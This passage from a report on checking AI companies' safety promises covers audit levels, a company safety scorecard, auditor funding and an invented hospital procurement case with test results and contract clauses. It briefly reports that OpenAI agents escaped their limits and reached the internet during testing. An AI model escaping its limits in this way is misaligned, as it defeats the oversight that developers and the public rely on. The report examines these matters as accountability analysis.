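| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and decision-making | Deliberate deception by the company | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review among the first audits at level 1. Several contributors to the paper work at METR or AIUC, so they have an interest in how people classify and value such work.

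The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for finding out who really decides on a release. At level 1, auditors mostly see an organisation chart and written assurances. At level 2, they can read release checklists and records of warnings, and ask staff how decisions happen in practice. They could then find out whether a safety officer had ever refused to approve a model, and what happened afterwards.

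An accurate audit of one system can also mislead people about the company, because a developer has many models and its best-known product may be the best controlled. An audit limited to ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. This was an advance, since outsiders usually see only finished products. But the assessment period ended on 16 March, about ten weeks before an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet. Because audits can become outdated in this way, Brundage and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring, with an audit's conclusions expiring when the facts behind them change.

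#### The accord's auditors

The White House accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the accord doesn't specify what level of audit they must buy. Desai points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her criticism is correct.

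The White House statement, as Stan reports it, names no auditors. In early December 2026, it was not easy to find an announcement from any signatory naming its auditor under the accord.

A common standard may come soon, though the companies being examined would help create it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to start a standards body by early 2027 that would have no government oversight. They know the technology better than anyone else, and a shared standard would make audits easier to compare. But they have reason to avoid writing a standard that any of them would fail.

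### Scorecards and studies of kept promises

Outsiders can grade a company on what it makes public, even without inside access. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

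| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, according to the Future of Life Institute's figures. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to dismiss.

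The experts' advice is more useful than the grades. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Both gaps also appear in the companies' own frameworks.

Some of the experts are prominent critics of the industry, and a different panel might have graded more generously. The index also shows how limited the evidence behind a scorecard can be. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the range of its tests. A team at OpenAI had already seen agents escape their limits during testing, but nobody outside the company could have known.

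*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

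The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. The researchers could credit only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. For a commitment like this one, a public scorecard partly measures how much a company publishes. Not For Private Gain had the same difficulty when it reviewed OpenAI's promises to the two attorneys general.

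When a grade is based on public evidence, anyone can look up the same documents and challenge it, which they can't do with a private audit. Public scoring also gives companies a reason to publish more. However, a careful company that publishes little can get a lower grade than a careless one with well-written documents.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with good access may still hesitate to write a damaging report about a company that is paying for the audit. Schellman and other certifiers charge the companies they assess, although accreditation bodies check their work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has accepted free credits for using their models. It also needs their permission to see anything confidential, and would soon lose most of its access if it offended every developer.

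Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. In 2000 Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. These reforms helped, but audits have continued to fail in other countries. The auditor of Wirecard, a German company, approved its accounts for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. The public tends to expect auditors to catch every fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts contain no serious errors.

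Brundage and colleagues would copy the better parts of this system. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before taking a job with one, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want alternatives to letting the audited company pay. All large developers could instead pay into a fund, and an independent body would appoint the auditors and pay them from it, so a developer could not punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else.

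Such a fund would not give the auditor a right to see anything. A company listed on an American stock exchange must file audited accounts every year, so an auditor refused important records can cause it serious trouble by withholding approval. An AI developer that refuses to show an auditor its records can usually end the audit and keep selling its models.

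## How a buyer can test a vendor's commitments before and after signing

A buyer without a safety laboratory can still ask an AI vendor who approves a release, read the documents that support the answer, write the vendor's promises into the contract, and measure how the product performs on the buyer's own work. It can't sit in on the vendor's board meetings or judge whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon, so for those matters it depends on regulators, outside reviewers and whatever the vendor publishes.

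Brackenmoor is an invented group of four English hospitals that receives 60,000 referral letters a year from family doctors, about 3,000 of them urgent. It wants a triage assistant to mark each letter urgent or routine. Clinicians will still read every letter, those marked urgent on the same day and those marked routine up to two weeks later. If the assistant marks an urgent letter as routine, a sick patient could wait up to two weeks longer for care.

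Two invented vendors reach the final round. Pellow is a large company that charges £240,000 a year and has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Its product uses a model from Larkfield, the developer that released a model before finishing its biology test. Tarnside has 40 employees, charges £290,000 a year, holds no certificates and uses a different developer's model.

### Ten questions to ask

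The White House budget director, Vought (2025), told American federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to request, at a minimum, a usage policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a card describing the model, system or data. The memo aims to keep ideological bias out of government AI and has little to do with safety. But any buyer can request the same items, and a vendor that sells to the government should have them ready.

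English hospitals can ask for more because an NHS standard, DCB0129, requires makers of health software to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to produce a hazard log and a written safety case. Software that ranks patients may also count as a medical device, which needs its own registration.

Brackenmoor sends both vendors ten questions and asks for written answers.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Document that proves it |
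|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release, and who can stop it? | Named people, at least one with no sales target | "Our leadership team" | Release procedure and the signed approval for this version |
| When did someone last use that power? | A date, a reason and the length of the delay | "It has never come up" | Release record, with secrets removed |
| Whose model is underneath, and which tests are incomplete? | The developer, the version and any open items | "A leading model" | System card and list of suppliers |
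| How often does the product miss an urgent case? | Error rates by type of error and patient group | One overall accuracy figure | Test report, signed and dated |
| Which uses did you refuse in the past year? | A count, with examples and reasons | "We take ethics seriously" | Extract from the review log |
| Whom do you tell when the model or policy changes? | A named contact at the buyer, weeks ahead | "We post updates online" | Change log and notice clause |
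| What was your last serious incident? | What happened and what changed afterwards | "None", from a vendor that keeps no count | Incident report |
| Who outside the company has checked you? | The scope of the check, including what it left out | A logo | Full report or statement of scope |
| What do you do with our data? | A fixed deletion date and no training on it | "We use it to improve our services" | Data agreement |
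| What will you pay if the product causes harm? | A sum, backed by insurance | "See our standard terms" | Draft contract and insurance certificate |

In reply to the first question, Pellow says that "senior leadership" reviews every release, but gives no names. Tarnside names its clinical safety officer, a doctor, and sends a record showing that she held back an update for 12 days in March because it handled letters about children badly. Tarnside chose which record to send, so Brackenmoor also asks to speak with her for half an hour without a salesperson present.

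A young company may truthfully say that nobody has ever stopped a release. The buyer can then ask who would decide to stop one outside working hours, and whether the chief executive could reverse that decision.

For the third question, Brackenmoor reads the system card for Larkfield's model and finds the biology test described as "ongoing". The test has almost no bearing on referral letters, but leaving it unfinished suggests that Larkfield breaks its own rules when it is in a hurry. Pellow's staff, who had not noticed the word, ask the reseller that supplies the model and hear nothing for three weeks. Vought had warned agencies that what a buyer can learn through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

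Even written answers may not bind the vendor, because many contracts include an "entire agreement" clause that excludes anything the vendor said before signing. Brackenmoor therefore attaches the answers to the contract and has the vendor confirm that they are true.

### Testing the product on old cases

Brackenmoor's most useful evidence comes from 1,200 of its own past letters. Staff remove the patients' names. They include 300 urgent letters, far more than a random sample would contain, because missed urgent cases matter most. Two consultants classify each letter separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Neither vendor sees the letters before the test.

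| | Pellow | Tarnside |
|---|---|---|
| All letters marked correctly | 1,128 of 1,200 (94%) | 1,092 of 1,200 (91%) |
| Urgent letters marked routine | 24 of 300 (8%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |
| Routine letters marked urgent | 48 of 900 (5.3%) | 99 of 900 (11%) |

Pellow is more accurate overall but would do more harm. Over a year, it would send about 240 urgent letters to the slow pile, compared with Tarnside's 90. Tarnside would put about 62 more routine letters a week in the same-day pile, which is a nuisance for the clinicians but a much smaller problem than 150 more sick patients waiting each year.

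Pellow could probably miss fewer urgent letters by marking more of the doubtful ones as urgent. Brackenmoor asks for this, and Pellow replies that all its customers share one setting.

A test of this size can't rule out rare errors. Even if a product had missed none of the 300 urgent letters, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 30 patients a year. Only 14 of the letters concern children under five, too few to compare the vendors on that group. The result also applies only to the versions Brackenmoor tested, so the contract has to cover later ones.

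### What standard terms disclaim

According to Reworked, a workplace technology publication, every major business AI provider's standard contract disclaims warranties of accuracy, excludes consequential losses (the knock-on costs of a failure) and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and Microsoft does not guarantee that Copilot's answers are suitable for making decisions.

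Promises to cover a customer's legal costs are also narrower than they look. *Contracting around AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that such a promise may apply only if the customer followed the product instructions exactly. The customer may also have to compensate the vendor for claims arising from its own use of the product.

Data terms can be just as one-sided. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts. In 92% of the AI contracts in TermScout's sample, the vendor claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%.

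Vendors can reasonably refuse to guarantee every answer, since a model that works by probability will make mistakes and such a guarantee would soon bankrupt them. But they can still promise an error rate, and they can certainly promise to tell customers when they change the model. Pellow's standard terms would limit its liability to £240,000, but a single claim for a serious injury can run to millions, and the patient would normally bring it against the hospital.

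### Terms that turn a promise into a duty

Buyers who want better terms can start from existing clauses. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies can attach to a main contract, and Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends it to private organisations too. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, introduced its own AI clause on 19 October 2026. Brackenmoor borrows from both, though it isn't required to use either.

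Vendors often refer to their policies "as updated from time to time", which lets them change part of the contract without the buyer's consent. Brackenmoor attaches dated copies of the release procedure and usage policy, and a later version applies only if the hospital agrees or the change makes the policy stricter. The GSA clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Without such a rule, a nurse who clicks "I agree" after an update might weaken the negotiated terms.

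*Notice of changes.* The GSA clause gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that makes the model's answers markedly more biased or less reliable, or that loosens its safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In that week, a worse model could sort more than a thousand of a hospital's letters. The June draft had included 30 days' notice before planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Brackenmoor asks for that notice. It also asks to stay on the old version until the new one has passed the 1,200-letter test, because notice is of little use to a customer that cannot refuse the change.

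Federal contractors must report a material violation of the GSA clause within 72 hours. Brackenmoor uses the same deadline but defines a reportable incident more broadly, as anything that delayed or could have delayed a patient, so that it also hears about near misses.

*Evidence and audit.* The EU clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial change. The auditors can interview staff and visit the premises, and the buyer may publish their conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix faults by the buyer's deadline is in default. The buyer pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach. A specialist audit could easily cost a large part of Brackenmoor's annual fee, so the hospital saves audits for emergencies. For routine checks, it relies on a cheaper clause that entitles it to the supplier's current quality documents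 on request, which must include an accountability framework like the one in Article 17 of the AI Act.

*Suspension and exit.* The US federal government can stop using a model at any time, without first proving a fault. If it ends a contract because the contractor broke the terms, it can also recover the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, which would be a maximum of £72,500 on Tarnside's price. Leaving is easier if the buyer can take its records. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), asks agencies to consider data portability so that they don't become dependent on one vendor, and British government guidelines from 2020 warn against the same dependence. The EU clauses require the supplier to hand over the system's logs when the contract ends.

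The EU clauses help least with liability. They cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but don't specify who pays when a patient is harmed. Brackenmoor asks for a separate limit of £2 million for claims over patient harm. A company with 40 employees could not pay that itself, so the hospital also requires proof of insurance every year.

#### The blank page on accuracy

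The EU model clauses require an appropriate level of accuracy but leave the level to an annex, whose only instruction is "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy an "empty shell". He argues that only a few skilled and well-funded public buyers could fill in the annexes properly, and that they hardly need the model clauses. Other buyers will end up accepting whatever the vendor proposes. He also warns that the shorter version for lower-risk systems has no default terms on audits or corrective action, so a buyer who starts from it may never notice that these are missing.

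He is right that the clauses don't supply a standard, but a buyer who has tested the product on its own cases already has a figure to put in the contract. Brackenmoor's annex reads, "The system will mark no more than 5% of urgent letters as routine in any quarter." The hospital can measure this without special testing because its clinicians eventually read every letter. It chose quarters because it receives only about 250 urgent letters a month. Even if Tarnside kept to its 3% miss rate, chance alone would push the monthly figure above 5% about once every two years.

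The buyer also has to write down what the product is for. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that under Australia's model clauses the seller must deliver a system that meets the buyer's "intended use". If Brackenmoor described that use only as "supports referral management", it would struggle to prove that a product had failed by missing urgent letters.

#### Promises the vendor cannot make

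Tarnside can promise what its own staff will do, but it doesn't control the company that trains the underlying model. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the US veterans' department. Under GSA's first draft of the clause, the firm would have had to certify that its model provider met every term, although its only agreement with the provider was a click-through contract it could not negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which speaks for federal suppliers, made a similar complaint in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

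A small vendor that signs such a promise anyway is probably hoping nobody will check. Brackenmoor prefers promises Tarnside can keep: to stay on one version of the model for as long as the developer offers it, pass on any warning within two working days, and repeat the hospital's test before switching. If the developer withdraws the model at short notice, Brackenmoor can end the contract without penalty.

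### How far bargaining power goes

Even the US government did not get all the terms it asked for. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have let it use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts read the draft as overriding vendors' safety policies. Like the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, GSA wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI. After suppliers objected, it limited the licence to each contract's purposes. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also protected trade secrets and gave contractors a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still had major objections in August.

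The government did keep the right to suspend a model at will, to run its own tests and to have its clause prevail over the vendor's terms. Few private buyers could get all of these from a leading developer. Large companies can often get a higher limit on liability, but IAPP notes that this tends to come with a more expensive version of the product. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists audit rights, incident notice and change management among the clauses becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for false output as still contested.

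A family doctors' practice with six staff will get none of this by asking, but it can buy through a larger body that negotiates for many organisations at once. Ireland's central purchasing office began consulting suppliers in February 2026 about AI for the whole public sector, according to the European Commission's *Irish Office of Government Procurement launches major AI procurement market consultation* (2026). Joint purchasing brings better terms, but a product chosen for 200 organisations may suit some of them badly, so each should still test it on its own cases.

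The practice can also start from a free template, such as the pro-buyer addendum that Business Law Today (2024) published for companies licensing AI. The practice can read the system card and search for reported incidents, though certificates and scorecards mostly cover procedures. An afternoon spent testing the product on 50 old letters would expose one that gets one letter in five wrong, though the sample is too small to measure a 3% error rate. If the vendor won't change its contract at all, the practice can pay by the month and keep its old system working so that it can leave quickly.

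### Brackenmoor's decision

Brackenmoor chooses Tarnside. The hospital will pay £50,000 a year more and expects about 150 fewer urgent patients to wait, or roughly £330 for each delay avoided. Tarnside also showed that a named person had stopped a release, and it accepted the terms on notice, version control and liability. Pellow offered a 10% discount but would not change its standard terms.

Pellow is far less likely than Tarnside to go out of business, and its SOC 2 report is better evidence of data security than anything Tarnside has. Brackenmoor would have hesitated much longer if Pellow had agreed to adjust its setting and let the hospital repeat the test. To limit the risk of choosing Tarnside, a small company, Brackenmoor signs for one year and has its own security staff inspect how Tarnside stores letters before any patient data leaves the hospital.

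The contract includes a schedule of checks.

| When | What Brackenmoor checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The installed version, on the 1,200 letters | No launch if it misses more than 5% of urgent letters |
| First three months | One hospital only, where clinicians read every letter the same day | The trial continues, and no patient waits because of an error |
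| Every quarter | Urgent letters marked routine, in total and by age group | Above 5%, the hospital suspends the assistant and Tarnside has 30 days to fix it |
| Every quarter | Whether clinicians notice 20 planted errors in the routine pile | Staff get more training and more time for each letter |
| At each notice of a new version | The new version, on old letters plus 200 recent ones | The hospital stays on the old version |
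| Every six months | Current policies against the dated copies, recent release records, and whether the safety officer is still in post | Tarnside's chief executive must explain in writing, and the hospital may leave |
| Every year | Incident list, insurance, and the developer's latest system card | The hospital renegotiates or does not renew |

The planted errors test whether hospital staff still check the assistant's work, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is mostly reliable. Brackenmoor also has to answer its own first question. A companion NHS standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that use health software to have a clinical safety officer too. Brackenmoor's officer can switch the assistant off on any day without asking the finance director. During the trial, staff spend one morning sorting letters by hand to make sure they still can.
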